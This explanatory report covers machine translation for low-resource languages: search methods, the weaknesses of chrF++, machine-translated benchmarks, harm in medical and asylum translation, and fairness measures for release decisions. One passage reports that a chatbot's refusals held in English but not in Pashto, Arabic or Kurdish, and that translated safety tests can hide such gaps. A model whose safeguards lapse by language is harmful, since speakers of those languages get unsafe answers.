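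Suppose the most probable first token has a probability of 0.5 and its most probable continuation has 0.4, so the sequence has a probability of 0.20. The second most probable first token has a probability of 0.4 and its most probable continuation has 0.9, which gives 0.36. Greedy decoding discards the second option at the first step, while a beam of width 2 keeps both and finds the more probable sequence.

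Hirak and colleagues translated from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, using beam widths of 1 (greedy decoding), 3, 5 and 7. About half of the languages did best with the widest beam, and the rest did best with a narrower one, which also takes less computation. Choenni and colleagues used greedy decoding for their per-language scores, so some of those scores would probably have been higher with a wider beam.

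Across all 364 pairs, the same factors as before explained only 9% of the variation in chrF++ gains. Grammar had no significant effect, but languages with more web text gained slightly more.

The factors did explain 53% of the variation in another measure, the increase in the probability the model assigned to its translations. This increase was larger for languages with less web text, more varied words and head-final order. In these languages, greedy decoding misses sentences to which the model assigns much higher probability, but finding them doesn't reliably raise the score. One explanation is that when a model has little training data in a language, its probabilities are a poor guide to sentence quality, so a wider search only finds more bad sentences with high probabilities. Developers could still choose the beam width separately for each language, which takes little effort to test.

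### Missing data on training text and grammar

The weakest part of these studies is their estimate of how much data each language has. Hirak and colleagues first tried to reconstruct the mix of languages in NLLB-200's training data, but gave up because Meta hadn't published details such as the amount of back-translated text. They instead used the size of each language's web text in a public collection, which is a poor guide to how much parallel text the language has. When a regression controls for data with a rough estimate, it can attribute part of the effect of data to grammar.

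The 364 pairs include only 52 target languages, and each appears seven times with the same grammar and the same amount of web text. Any conclusion about grammar therefore rests on 52 cases, and the statistical tests probably make the grammar effects look more certain than they are.

Linguists have collected the necessary measurements for only those 52 languages. Some of the more detailed measures of word forms exist for only 33 languages in FLORES+. Well-documented languages usually also have more text, so the regression is least informative about languages like Fon, where the gaps are largest.

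A cleaner test would train identical models on the same sentences in many languages, but few collections of such sentences exist. Researchers have mostly used the proceedings of the European Parliament, which cover a narrow range of languages, or the Bible.

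## What happens when weak translation is built into other AI systems

Developers use machine translation to make test questions and training text for other AI models, and hospitals and asylum seekers use it for documents that affect people's lives. The evidence of harm is strongest in medicine, where professional translators have counted dangerous errors by language. For training data and asylum cases, the evidence is mostly individual examples, and the link between a bad translation and a bad outcome is often inferred.

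### Machine-translated tests

Tests of language models are usually written in English first and translated into only a few other languages. Developers who want to test more languages often use machine translation. Choenni and colleagues examined how much this distorts the results. They used NLLB-200 to translate four tests, which already existed in 7 to 15 languages, into 198 languages. Depending on the test, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, or picks the likelier ending of a story.

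Where human translations existed, the accuracy of the three models tested differed by an average of only 2.6 points between the human and machine versions. The differences were much larger in some languages. On the cause-and-effect test, XLM-R got 49% right in human-translated Quechua, about what guessing would give, and 59% in machine-translated Quechua. In Swahili, its score fell from 66% with the human translation to 58% with the machine translation. Another model, Aya, did worse on the machine-translated stories in nine of ten languages, including by eight points in Basque, Burmese and Russian.

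The team found no meaningful correlation between chrF++ and accuracy, and concluded that the translations were good enough. That conclusion is open to some doubt because, in nine of ten combinations of model and test, chrF++ correlated more strongly with accuracy on the machine-translated version than on the human-translated one. Bad translations that lower accuracy would produce this pattern, but each correlation is based on at most 15 languages.

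The translated tests also showed that existing tests tend to overestimate accuracy in low-resource languages, because models mostly did better in the few they include than in low-resource languages generally. Choenni and colleagues put the overestimate at up to 7% in their introduction. On the cause-and-effect test, it was 4.7 points for XLM-R (66.4% against 61.7%) and 8.7 points for BLOOMz. On the story test, it was almost 15 points for BLOOMz. Aya scored slightly higher on the wider set of languages in two of three tests.

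All of these averages come from machine-translated questions. NLLB-200 translates the added languages worse on the whole, so part of the drop may come from garbled questions. The same doubt applies to machine-translated safety tests. If a dangerous request turns into nonsense in translation, a harmless answer doesn't show that the model would refuse the real request.

Choenni and colleagues warn that their result may hold only for multiple-choice tests of this kind. Question-answering sets are harder to translate because the answer is often a name or a date that must still match the passage after translation. *TIGQA* (2024), which presents a question-answering set in Tigrinya, reports a trial machine translation of 150 items from a well-known English set. Many words were translated as their opposites, such as "start" as "finish", and a question-answering model's accuracy changed with the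 quality of the translation.

### M3Kang's filter

Some developers translate everything and then delete the bad translations. Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), in *M3Kang*, did this with 1,747 problems from the Kangaroo Math Competition, a school contest, which they translated into 108 languages. No human translations existed to score against, so they used back-translation as a check:

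1. They translated each problem from English into the target language.
2. Four other translation models, including NLLB-200, translated it back into English.
3. They computed chrF++ between the original English and each of the four results, and kept the highest score.
4. They deleted the problem in that language if the score was below 0.625 (62.5 on a 100-point scale).

The cut-off is a rough estimate. The team set a chrF++ of 0.5 against a human reference as the threshold for a good translation. They called this choice arbitrary, but based it on the level the best systems reach for high-resource languages, which is about 0.5. On FLORES-200 sentences, the score against the reference was about 0.8 times the back-translation score, so they divided 0.5 by 0.8 to get the back-translation cut-off. The two scores were only loosely related, with rank correlations from 0.15 for Spanish to 0.42 for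 German.

The filter compares only English texts, so differences in script don't affect it, but it still removes most of the problems in many low-resource languages. The table also shows a stricter version of the set, with a cut-off of 0.85.

| Language | Kept at 0.625 | Share of all problems | Kept at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1,702 | 97% | 1,427 |
| Tagalog | 1,652 | 95% | 1,011 |
| Swahili | 1,575 | 90% | 649 |
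| Hungarian | 973 | 56% | 157 |
| Basque | 574 | 33% | 55 |
| Yoruba | 290 | 17% | 33 |
| Nuer | 110 | 6% | 2 |

Seven languages, including Nuer, Twi and Bambara, each had between 110 and 114 problems left. These similar totals suggest that about 110 problems pass almost regardless of the translation, perhaps because they consist mostly of numbers. Nuer may therefore have almost no properly translated problems in the set.

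The filter may be deleting good Yoruba translations that the four models can't read. Hungarian loses 44% of its problems even though it has far more text than Swahili, possibly because its grammar is so unlike English that translating it back into English changes the wording. To check the filter, people rated 140 translations in Spanish, French, Korean and Basque, and their ratings correlated well with the filter (0.73 to 0.87). The team didn't run this check on any language that lost over 80% of its problems.

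Deleting problems can also change how hard the test is. For each of the 16 languages in its experiments, the team compared each model's English accuracy on the surviving problems with its accuracy on the full set. The difference was too large for Estonian, Lithuanian, Lingala and Tsonga, so the team left these four out when it compared languages. That left three of the five low-resource languages, Afrikaans, Swahili and Maltese, which had each kept at least 90% of their problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 76.2% right in high-resource languages and 75.4% in low-resource ones (including Lingala and Tsonga), but the low-resource average doesn't include Yoruba, Twi or Nuer, so this is little evidence that the gap has closed for them.

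Translation can also make a weak model more useful. When Torres-Camps and colleagues gave two small Qwen models NLLB-200's English translation alongside each problem, the gap between high- and low-resource languages shrank from 7.1 to 2.5 points for one model and from 12.3 to 3.1 for the other. The test favours this method, though, because the filter, which used NLLB-200 as one of its models, had already removed the problems that are hard to translate back into English.

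### Machine-translated training text

For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the few large collections of clean text, so developers rely on it for training. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that Kenneth Wehr deleted almost all of the Greenlandic edition when he took it over. In 2025 he asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine-translated text.

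Weak translation can create a feedback loop. Someone who may not know the language pastes a bad translation into Wikipedia. Developers collect the page as a sample of the language and train the next model on it. The model learns the translation's invented words and English-like sentences, and people use it to write more pages. A few thousand bad articles would make little difference among millions of good ones in English, but they can make up most of the collection in Greenlandic.

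The first step of the loop is well documented, but the rest is mostly inferred. None of this reporting measures how much worse a model gets after training on such pages. Developers can break the loop by filtering the text or adding clean human translations, although good filters are hard to build for small languages. Larger Wikipedia editions have a related problem. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles*, editors restricted some paid contributors after their AI translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences.

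Developers also translate training data on purpose, and the results can be usable. For *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Tetun, a language of East Timor, reviewers rated human and language-model translations of the same 100 documents. The human translations averaged 4.53 for medical accuracy and 4.33 for fluency, compared with 4.18 and 3.86 for the model's. The model trailed people slightly more on fluency than on accuracy, so a system trained on its translations would probably learn the facts better than it learned natural Tetun.

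Some translation errors do more damage in training data than their number suggests, because they repeat. In *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024), a bilingual annotator examined 2,200 machine-translated Arabic posts about mental health. The system consistently translated the Gulf Arabic word for "want" as "father", so a post that meant "I want to die now" became "My father is now dead". A program trained on these translations to find people at risk of suicide would learn to overlook such posts. Arabic is a high-resource language, but dialects caused around a third of the critical errors.

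### Medical instructions

The best measurements come from hospital discharge instructions, which tell patients what medicines to take and when to come back. An early study, *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger et al., 2021), had volunteers read Google Translate's versions of 20 common instructions in their native languages and explain them in English. The translations kept the meaning in 94% of cases in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 82.5% in Korean, 82% in Chinese, 77.5% in Vietnamese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. In one Armenian translation, an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain became an instruction to take an anti-tank missile. Only two people judged the Armenian translations, so the true figure for Armenian could be from about 40% to 70%.

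Later research used longer and more realistic texts. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) used 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families, split into 148 sections. Microsoft's Azure AI Translator and professional translators each translated every section. Other professional translators, who didn't know which version was which, marked errors that could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

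| Language | Machine: sections with such errors | Professional: sections with such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

Almost every Somali section had an error that mattered. The hospital tried to improve the system with its own translated leaflets, but Microsoft didn't offer that option for Somali. The Chinese translations were also bad, even though enormous amounts of Chinese text exist, so a hospital can't use resource labels to judge which languages are safe. *Google Translate Error Analysis for Mental Healthcare Information* (2024) supports this. It found seven errors in Romanian translations of information from Britain's National Health Service that could put a patient's life at risk, and none in Turkish.

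Language models do better than older translation systems in most of these comparisons. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the review *Beyond translation* reports accuracy of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. The 52% for Chinese in Seattle is much lower partly because it is based on sections rather than sentences. If nine in ten sentences are right and a section has four sentences, about a third of sections will contain an error.

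*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared tools as they were in September 2024. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot each produced potentially harmful Albanian translations of two of the four sets of instructions. ChatGPT-4 produced none in any of the three languages tested, but with four texts and one translator per language, this could easily be luck. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on six languages. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, it did particularly badly in Armenian and Somali.

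*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the gap is closing. Four leading models from late 2025 translated 22 patient leaflets into eight languages and back into English, and an encoder measured how close in meaning the results were to the originals. Tagalog scored 0.950 and Haitian Creole 0.955, against 0.954 for Spanish. A 2024 study had found considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole, according to Medical Xpress' *Machine translations similar to professionals for Spanish, Portuguese discharge instructions* (2024), so models have probably improved since then.

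These results may not extend to many other languages. Tagalog and Haitian Creole are among the easier low-resource languages, and both kept around 90% or more of their problems in M3Kang. The leaflets were polished public documents that the models may have seen in training, while real discharge notes are messier. No person rated the translations, and Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can miss an invented dose or a "do not take" that has become "take". They conclude that their data can't justify relaxing human review.

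US rules already require a qualified person to check machine translations of critical medical text. In the six-language study, professionals took 7.1 minutes to correct a ChatGPT-4o translation, compared with 16.8 minutes to write their own, and evaluators preferred the corrected versions more often. But qualified Somali or Armenian reviewers are scarce, and without them many patients get nothing in their language. In a study cited by Wu and colleagues, only 8% of patients who preferred another language received instructions in it. A machine translation is probably better than an English leaflet for a Spanish speaker, but it could well have been worse for a Somali speaker in Seattle.

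### Asylum cases

Researchers don't seem to have measured error rates in translated asylum documents, as they have for discharge instructions. The evidence consists of individual cases, many of them from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of volunteer and professional translators. Rest of World, a news site, reported that a translation tool had changed "I" to "we" throughout a Pashto speaker's written statement. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that the authorities rejected her asylum claim as a result.

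Such an error could lead to an asylum claim being rejected. Asylum officers compare the written statement with what the applicant says in an interview. If the statement describes something that happened to "us" and the applicant describes being alone, the officer may conclude that the story is made up. Neither report includes the decision, so outsiders can't check how much the pronoun mattered.

In 2023 the network told the news site Context that one of its translators had seen machine-translation problems in about 40% of the Afghan cases he worked on. People probably go to such translators because something has gone wrong, so the share among all Afghan cases could be much lower. It was also unclear how much US immigration authorities used these tools. The network provides human translation, so it has an interest in the answer, but it also sees files that researchers don't.

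In *AA v SOSHD*, Lee (2026) describes a British immigration tribunal that had to consider how much weight to give a witness letter translated by ChatGPT.

### Errors that readers can't see

Most people who use machine translation can't read one of the two languages, so they judge the result by how it reads. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites earlier research that found clumsy wording lowers people's trust in a translation more than wrong meaning does. "My father is now dead" is perfect English, so nothing in it would make a reader suspicious. As models write more fluently, readers lose their main warning sign. This is probably a greater risk for translation into English, where models write well even when they get the source's meaning wrong.

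A translation can also add insults or obscenities that the source doesn't contain. Alastruey and colleagues found that automatic checks flagged less than 1.5% of OMT's translations for this, though not every flag is correct. The checks may also miss offensive words in languages without good word lists or classifiers, so a low rate in a small language is weaker evidence that translations are clean than a low rate in French.

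Translation can add bias when the target language forces a choice that the source leaves open. The Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" means either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and a system that always writes "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses adds a stereotype. The choice of pronoun barely affects the chrF++ score. If the reference is "he is a doctor", the translation "she is a doctor" scores 91.

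Safeguards that developers test mainly in English may also work less reliably in other languages. In Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, linguists found that a chatbot sometimes refused to list herbal remedies for serious symptoms in English but never refused in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.

### Why no chrF++ score means "safe to use"

Nobody has validated a chrF++ score above which a translation is safe for a hospital, a court or any other use. M3Kang's cut-off of 0.625 is for maths problems, and it is based on a number the team called arbitrary. Applying it to a medical instruction such as "do not take this medicine with food" would be dangerous.

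| Output | chrF++ |
|---|---|
| take this medicine with food | 81.6 |
| take this medicine on an empty stomach | 49.7 |

A cut-off of 62.5 would let through the first translation, which reverses the instruction, and block the second, which is correct. No cut-off would let through only the correct one, because the dangerous one has the higher score.

An average score over a test set hides serious errors that are rare, because a system that translates 999 sentences correctly but drops "not" from the thousandth scores almost the same as one that makes no mistakes. The standard test sets also contain mostly general text, such as the news and travel articles in FLORES+, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a system can translate dosage instructions or witness statements. The chrF++ scale also differs between languages, so a cut-off that worked for Spanish would correspond to a different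 level of quality in Amharic or Chinese.

To validate a cut-off, researchers would need people to rate the harm in many translations, one language and one kind of text at a time, and then check whether any score separates the harmful translations from the rest. They would also have to decide how much harm is acceptable, since even the professionals in Seattle made errors that mattered in 7% to 20% of sections.

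Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a proposal by some medical researchers to test patients' understanding instead. Patients would read the translated instructions and say what they should do, and a tool would be approved only if they understood at least as well as patients who read a certified human translation. A patient who read the mistranslation "take this medicine with food" would give the wrong answer, whatever its chrF++ score. But the test needs patients and professional translators for every language, and both are hardest to find for the languages that machines translate worst.

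## Ways to measure fairness across languages, and decisions about release

No chrF++ score shows that a translation is safe, but developers still have to choose between systems that are good at different languages and decide which languages to offer. Both decisions depend on what they consider fair, so two teams that agree on every score can still pick different systems.

### Utility and demand

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, separate how well a technology works in a language (utility) from how much people need it there (demand). Utility is the score divided by the best possible score. For translation, they divided BLEU by 70, the highest score they found, which was between Serbian and Croatian. A BLEU of 35 gives a utility of 0.5.

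Demand is a weight for each language, and the weights add up to 1:

demand = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

Here n is the number of speakers and τ is a number from 0 to 1 that the analyst chooses. At τ = 1, a language with twice as many speakers counts twice as much, and at τ = 0 every language counts the same. The global score is the sum of each language's utility multiplied by its demand. It is 0 if nobody benefits from the technology and 1 if it works perfectly in every language.

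Suppose there are only two languages, one with 100 million speakers and a utility of 0.8, the other with 1 million speakers and a utility of 0.2.

| τ | Weight of the small language | Global score | Gain from raising the small language to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.79 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.75 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.300 |

The value of τ, which sets how much a language's number of speakers counts, determines where more work would be most useful. When languages are weighted by speakers, Blasi and colleagues' priorities include Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current systems already serve well. Intermediate weights favour languages that are both large and badly served, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Equal weights favour small Indigenous languages such as Warlpiri in Australia and North Sami in Scandinavia. Data cannot settle the value of τ, because it depends on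 whether good technology is owed to each speaker or to each language.

Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between a score and its real usefulness may be complicated. Their method also treats all speakers of a language alike, but in one set of question-answering results, utility was about 10% lower for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for Swahili speakers in Kenya.

### Equal scores and the worst-served language

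A weighted average can rise because a system got better at the languages it already handled well. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, therefore also measure inequality between languages with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when all languages have the same score and approaches 1 when a single language has all the points. It falls if points move from the best-scoring language to the worst, or if every language gains the same number of points, and it stays the same if every score doubles. They also score how easily people can run a model, based on its memory use and its speed on an ordinary processor, since a good model is little help to someone whose device can't run it.

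*GlobalBench* (2023) tracks utility and equity over time. It calculates equity from the best system submitted for each language, so it measures the progress of the whole field. Any single system that people use may perform much less equally across languages.

Equality alone is a poor goal, because a system that scores 20 in every language is equal but probably useless. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) prefer a rule based on the philosopher John Rawls's ideas, under which developers choose the model whose lowest-scoring language scores highest and break ties by the second-lowest. In one comparison on labelling words by part of speech, XLM-R averaged 72.6 and scored 15.9 in its worst language, while a translation-based model called MMTE averaged 72.3 and scored 43.1 in its worst. Most developers would have picked XLM-R,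 because they usually choose by simple average, but its average was only 0.3 points higher and its lowest score was 27 points lower.

Choudhury and Deshpande also show that this rule is the cautious choice when it isn't known how much each language will matter in future, because it picks the model that does best under the least favourable language weights.

The rule considers only the lowest score, so it can't distinguish a system that serves most languages badly from one that serves only one language badly. It also makes the decision depend on one language, whose score may be wrong. With chrF++, the lowest-scoring language could easily be Chinese, or one like Jinghpaw whose reference translations are full of errors. Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking such outliers before applying any rule.

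They also describe the view that a gap is acceptable if it reflects the work people put into a language, such as building datasets, but not if it reflects luck, such as a grammar that resembles English. However, luck also affects how much work a language gets. Blasi and colleagues found that the estimated GDP of a language's users predicts the number of research papers about it better than the number of users does.

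### Floors, counts and costs

Another approach is to check whether translation is good enough to use, and ignore differences above that level. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on pandemic-related text in 36 languages. They called a system usable for a language if it scored above 45 on chrF++ and above 30 on BLEU, and borderline if it passed only one of the two.

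The analysis focused especially on "priority" languages, which the aid organisation Translators without Borders had chosen from translation requests during the pandemic or for their importance to its partners. About half of these languages had a usable system for translation into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one for translation out of English, the direction needed for health warnings. Among the African languages in the test, only Swahili, Lingala and Arabic had usable systems in both directions.

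The floor's two thresholds are weakly supported. The 45 comes from Meta's work on detecting offensive text in translations, and the 30 from a rule of thumb in Google's documentation. Bansal and colleagues call both somewhat arbitrary, although a small human evaluation of translations into English roughly supported them. The floor is probably least reliable for translations out of English, which have had no such check. The best Amharic score was 35.8, and chrF++ tends to give text in the Ethiopic script low scores, so a good Amharic translation might fail. Khmer may have passed too easily, because the team scored it with character-based versions of both metrics, which they say tend to inflate scores.

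Meta's teams often count the languages that score above a quality threshold. In the Bible test by Alastruey and colleagues, the number of languages that Meta's systems translate passably into English doubled between NLLB-200 and OMT-LLaMA, while the number they translate well didn't change, so the apparent progress depends on the threshold. A count also ignores differences in quality above the threshold. OMT-LLaMA can translate into far more languages than OMT-NLLB, but OMT-NLLB translates better into many of the better-resourced ones.

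Lee and colleagues apply a standard of equal token counts. They divide the number of tokens in a language by the number for the same sentences in English, so a ratio of 1 means the counts are equal. They also calculate a Gini coefficient for the average number of tokens per sentence. Their results with a parity-aware tokenizer showed that equal token counts don't guarantee good quality.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

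Alastruey and colleagues' averages for translation out of English on FLORES+ show that the choice of fairness standard can change which model looks better. Google's Gemma 3 scores 58.6 for high-resource languages and 26.4 for very low-resource languages, while NLLB-200 scores 57.2 and 32.5.

| Standard | Gemma 3 | NLLB-200 | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 42.5 | 44.9 | NLLB-200 |
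| Average with 90% on high, 10% on very low | 55.4 | 54.7 | Gemma 3 |
| Gap between the groups | 32.2 | 24.7 | NLLB-200 |
| Gini coefficient of the two averages | 0.19 | 0.14 | NLLB-200 |
| Score of the worse-served group | 26.4 | 32.5 | NLLB-200 |
| Groups above a chrF++ of 45 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | tie |

Gemma 3 leads by 1.4 points in the high group and trails by 6.1 points in the very low group. If w is the weight on the high group, Gemma 3 has the higher weighted average when 1.4w > 6.1(1 − w), or when w is above about 81%. Weighting these two groups by speakers would probably put far more than 81% on the high group, because it contains many of the world's largest languages. But the calculation leaves out the levels in between, which include languages with tens of millions of speakers, such as Swahili and Burmese.

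Which model comes out ahead also depends on the test set. On BOUQuET, NLLB-200 has a higher average score than Gemma 3 at all five resource levels when translating out of English, though only by 0.3 points at the high level. No weighting of the levels could therefore put Gemma 3 ahead. Economists call this Pareto dominance, and Choudhury and Deshpande note that developers rarely find such a clear winner.

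Raw chrF++ points are a poor unit for these weighted averages, because a one-point gain in French may not represent the same improvement as a one-point gain in Wolof. The human ratings of OMT-LLaMA showed that a lead of a few points can correspond to a large difference in quality. The 6.1-point difference in the very low group may therefore matter much more to readers than its size suggests, or hardly at all if both systems' output is unusable.

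Small errors also change the break-even weight substantially. If Gemma 3's lead in the high group were 0.4 points instead of 1.4, the weight would rise from 81% to 94%. If the lead were 2.4 points, the weight would fall to 72%.

Ratios have a further problem because zero is not the natural baseline for chrF++. Unrelated sentences in a Latin-script language can score about 15. Subtracting 15 from all four averages would raise the Gini coefficient from 0.19 to 0.29 for Gemma 3 and from 0.14 to 0.21 for NLLB-200. Gemma 3's scores would still be more unequal, but the size of the inequality depends on the choice of baseline, which researchers rarely discuss. Dividing a score by the best possible score, as Blasi and colleagues do, has the same weakness.

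### Separating weak models from hard tests

Averages over several tests are also flawed because languages don't all appear in the same tests. In MEGA, a collection of multilingual tests, Haitian Creole appears only in a cause-and-effect test that is fairly easy for models. A simple average ranks it among the ten best-served languages. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) ranks it 34th after adjusting for the test's difficulty.

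They treat each score as a sum of parts: an overall average, an effect of the language, an effect of the test, an effect of the model, and whatever is left over. A regression estimates all of these from the full set of published scores. The team then calculates four quantities:

- Performance potential is the score that a typical model would get for a given language on a given test (the overall average plus the effects of the language and the test).
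- The performance realisation ratio is a model's actual score divided by that potential. A ratio of 1.2 means that the model did 20% better than a typical one.
- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a model's ratios divided by their average. A low value means that the model is about equally far above or below the typical score in every language.
- Language potential is a language's performance potential averaged over all the tests, which shows how well current models serve it.

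The idea suits chrF++ because dividing by what other models score in the same language removes much of the effect of the script. For example, if Gemma 3 and Qwen3 stand for the whole population of models, the potential for each target language is the mean of their two average FLORES-200 scores for that language.

| Target language | Gemma 3 score | Qwen3 score | Potential | Gemma 3 ratio | Qwen3 ratio |
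|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 55.7 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Swahili | 49.0 | 28.9 | 39.0 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Chinese | 21.5 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Amharic | 24.5 | 7.9 | 16.2 | 1.51 | 0.49 |

Gemma 3's lowest raw score is in Chinese, but both models have ratios close to 1 in Chinese and French. The ratios clearly show Qwen3's weakness in Amharic and Swahili, whereas its raw score for Swahili is well above its score for Chinese. A real analysis would need many more models, because with only two, each model's own score makes up half of the standard it is compared with.

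Hu and colleagues applied the method to 1,364 scores from MEGA, covering 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. Stronger models were not always fairer. Two older and smaller models, mT5-Base and mBERT, had lower average ratios than GPT-4 but less variation between languages. Among OpenAI's models, though, the newer ones were stronger and varied less between languages, so there is no general trade-off between quality and fairness. The language rankings were similar on two other test collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.79 for the languages they shared with MEGA.

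The main objection is to how Hu and colleagues define fairness. They call a model fair if it lets every language reach the level that is realistic with current resources. If every model scores 20 in Fon, the potential for Fon is about 20, and a model that scores 20 there gets a ratio of about 1. The ratios can therefore show that one model handles Fon worse than others do, but not that the whole field neglects it. Language potential does show that, although for chrF++ it would bring the script effects back in. The variation measure also counts unusually good results as unevenness, so Gemma 3's high ratio in Amharic makes it look less fair than a typical ratio would.

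The regression also assumes that the effects of language, test and model add up, so it can't represent a test that is unusually hard in one language. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they haven't shown that lower variation means a fairer result for users.

### Release or withhold?

Meta published NLLB-200 in 2022 with a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it may fail. In the card, Meta lists research as the main use and single sentences as the input, and rules out commercial deployment, medical and legal text, whole documents and certified translations. Meta had tested the model mainly on text from Wikimedia sites, and it warns that a language may have variations that the model doesn't capture.

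People used the model outside research from the start. According to Weights & Biases' *Meta Releases NLLB New Open Source Model Able To Translate 200 Languages*, it was added to Wikipedia's Content Translation tool, which editors use to translate articles. This use is more defensible than translating a hospital leaflet, because Meta tested the model most on this kind of text and editors can correct the drafts. Some editors don't correct them, as the poor state of several small Wikipedias shows.

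Meta also made a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the model for Wikipedia and published its chrF++ scores for translation from English into 25 languages. The scores range from 60.6 for Occitan, a language of southern France, to 21.3 for Cantonese. A developer who released translation only for languages above Bansal and colleagues' chrF++ floor of 45 would drop 11 of the 25. Those 11 include Wolof (31.8) and Aymara (29.2), but also Simplified Chinese (24.2), whose score is low partly because of the metric itself.

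The case for withholding languages that a model translates poorly is that warnings rarely reach the people who need them. A patient who receives a translated leaflet is unlikely to see the model card and often can't check the text against the English. Developers also can't take back a model's weights once they are public, and bad translations posted online can end up in the training data of later models.

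The case for release starts with what people would have without the system. According to Bansal and colleagues, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic official health information was available only in high-resource languages, and most of the priority languages had no commercial translation system. Aid workers who can't use machine translation may have to use English, French or a regional trade language, which many of the people they want to reach don't speak. Bansal and colleagues argue that in a crisis it doesn't matter which provider's system people use, so long as it is usable. This argument supports using any system above a minimum quality, but not one whose output is nonsense. They concluded that machine translation isn't ready for most priority languages.

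Lundin and colleagues, who predicted GPT-4o's chrF scores without reading its translations, warn that companies could use such predictions to deny translation to speakers of languages with low predicted scores. They therefore recommend the predictions only for diagnosing problems. Funders might also mistake low scores for a fixed property of a language, when they reflect a lack of data and research. The predictions are too rough for release decisions because, given their average error, a language predicted to score 40 could easily fall on either side of a floor of 45.

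Developers can resolve much of this dispute by deciding separately for each direction and use. An aid worker who reads a garbled English translation can often see that something is wrong and ask again, but the recipient of a garbled health warning may have no way to check it. Bansal and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since far more priority languages had usable translation into English than out of it. For translation out of English into the weakest languages, it seems reasonable to offer drafts to bilingual reviewers but not finished text to the public. This still leaves out communities without reviewers, for whom the choice between a bad translation and none remains hard.

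Decisions to approve a translation system need to be revisited because commercial systems change. Google Translate's chrF++ score from Somali into English was 57.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026 on the same test. A clinic that approved it in 2023 could have been using a much worse system two years later without knowing.

### Speakers' control over tests and data

Speakers of low-resource languages usually join these projects as paid translators or raters, after someone else has chosen the text, the tasks and the standard of quality. For FLORES-200, Meta picked English sentences and set the 90% threshold for accepting translations. Translators without Borders chose its priority languages partly based on requests, which is closer to what people need. But Bansal and colleagues' test covered only translation to and from English, and they acknowledge that many aid organisations work in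 other languages.

Speakers might want other tools before better translation. Choudhury and Deshpande point out that in some languages a predictive keyboard or speech recognition could be more useful than the tasks researchers usually test. A global score built from benchmark results can't show this, because it includes only the tasks researchers chose.

Control over language data is even more limited. Meta built most of NLLB-200's training data from public web pages without asking their writers. It released an index from which others can rebuild the mined sentence pairs, and copyright stays with the original authors. An author can ask the web archive behind the data to remove a page. This protects individual writers but gives the speakers of a language no say as a group. Meta's researchers acknowledged that some communities may object to technology companies with few ties to them profiting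 from their languages, and called for closer work with local institutions.

Letting a translation model retrieve examples from a separate data collection might give communities more control. Alastruey and colleagues adapted the 8-billion-parameter OMT-LLaMA to languages it handles badly, both by this method and by fine-tuning it on the same extra data. The table gives average chrF++ scores for 20 difficult languages on BOUQuET.

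| Method | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 24.1 | 29.9 |
| Retrieval | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Both | 29.3 | 36.7 |

For translation into English, retrieval gave nearly all of the benefit. A community could in principle keep the text used for retrieval on its own server, charge for access or withdraw it later, which is much harder once a company has trained a model on the text. The team didn't test that arrangement. Retrieval helped less with translation out of English, where these languages most need improvement.

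### What to report for each language

People can check or replace a fairness standard only if developers publish scores for each language. Hu and colleagues had to keep their statistical model simple because many multilingual benchmarks report only averages across languages. With separate scores, a health ministry could calculate its own average for the languages its patients speak.

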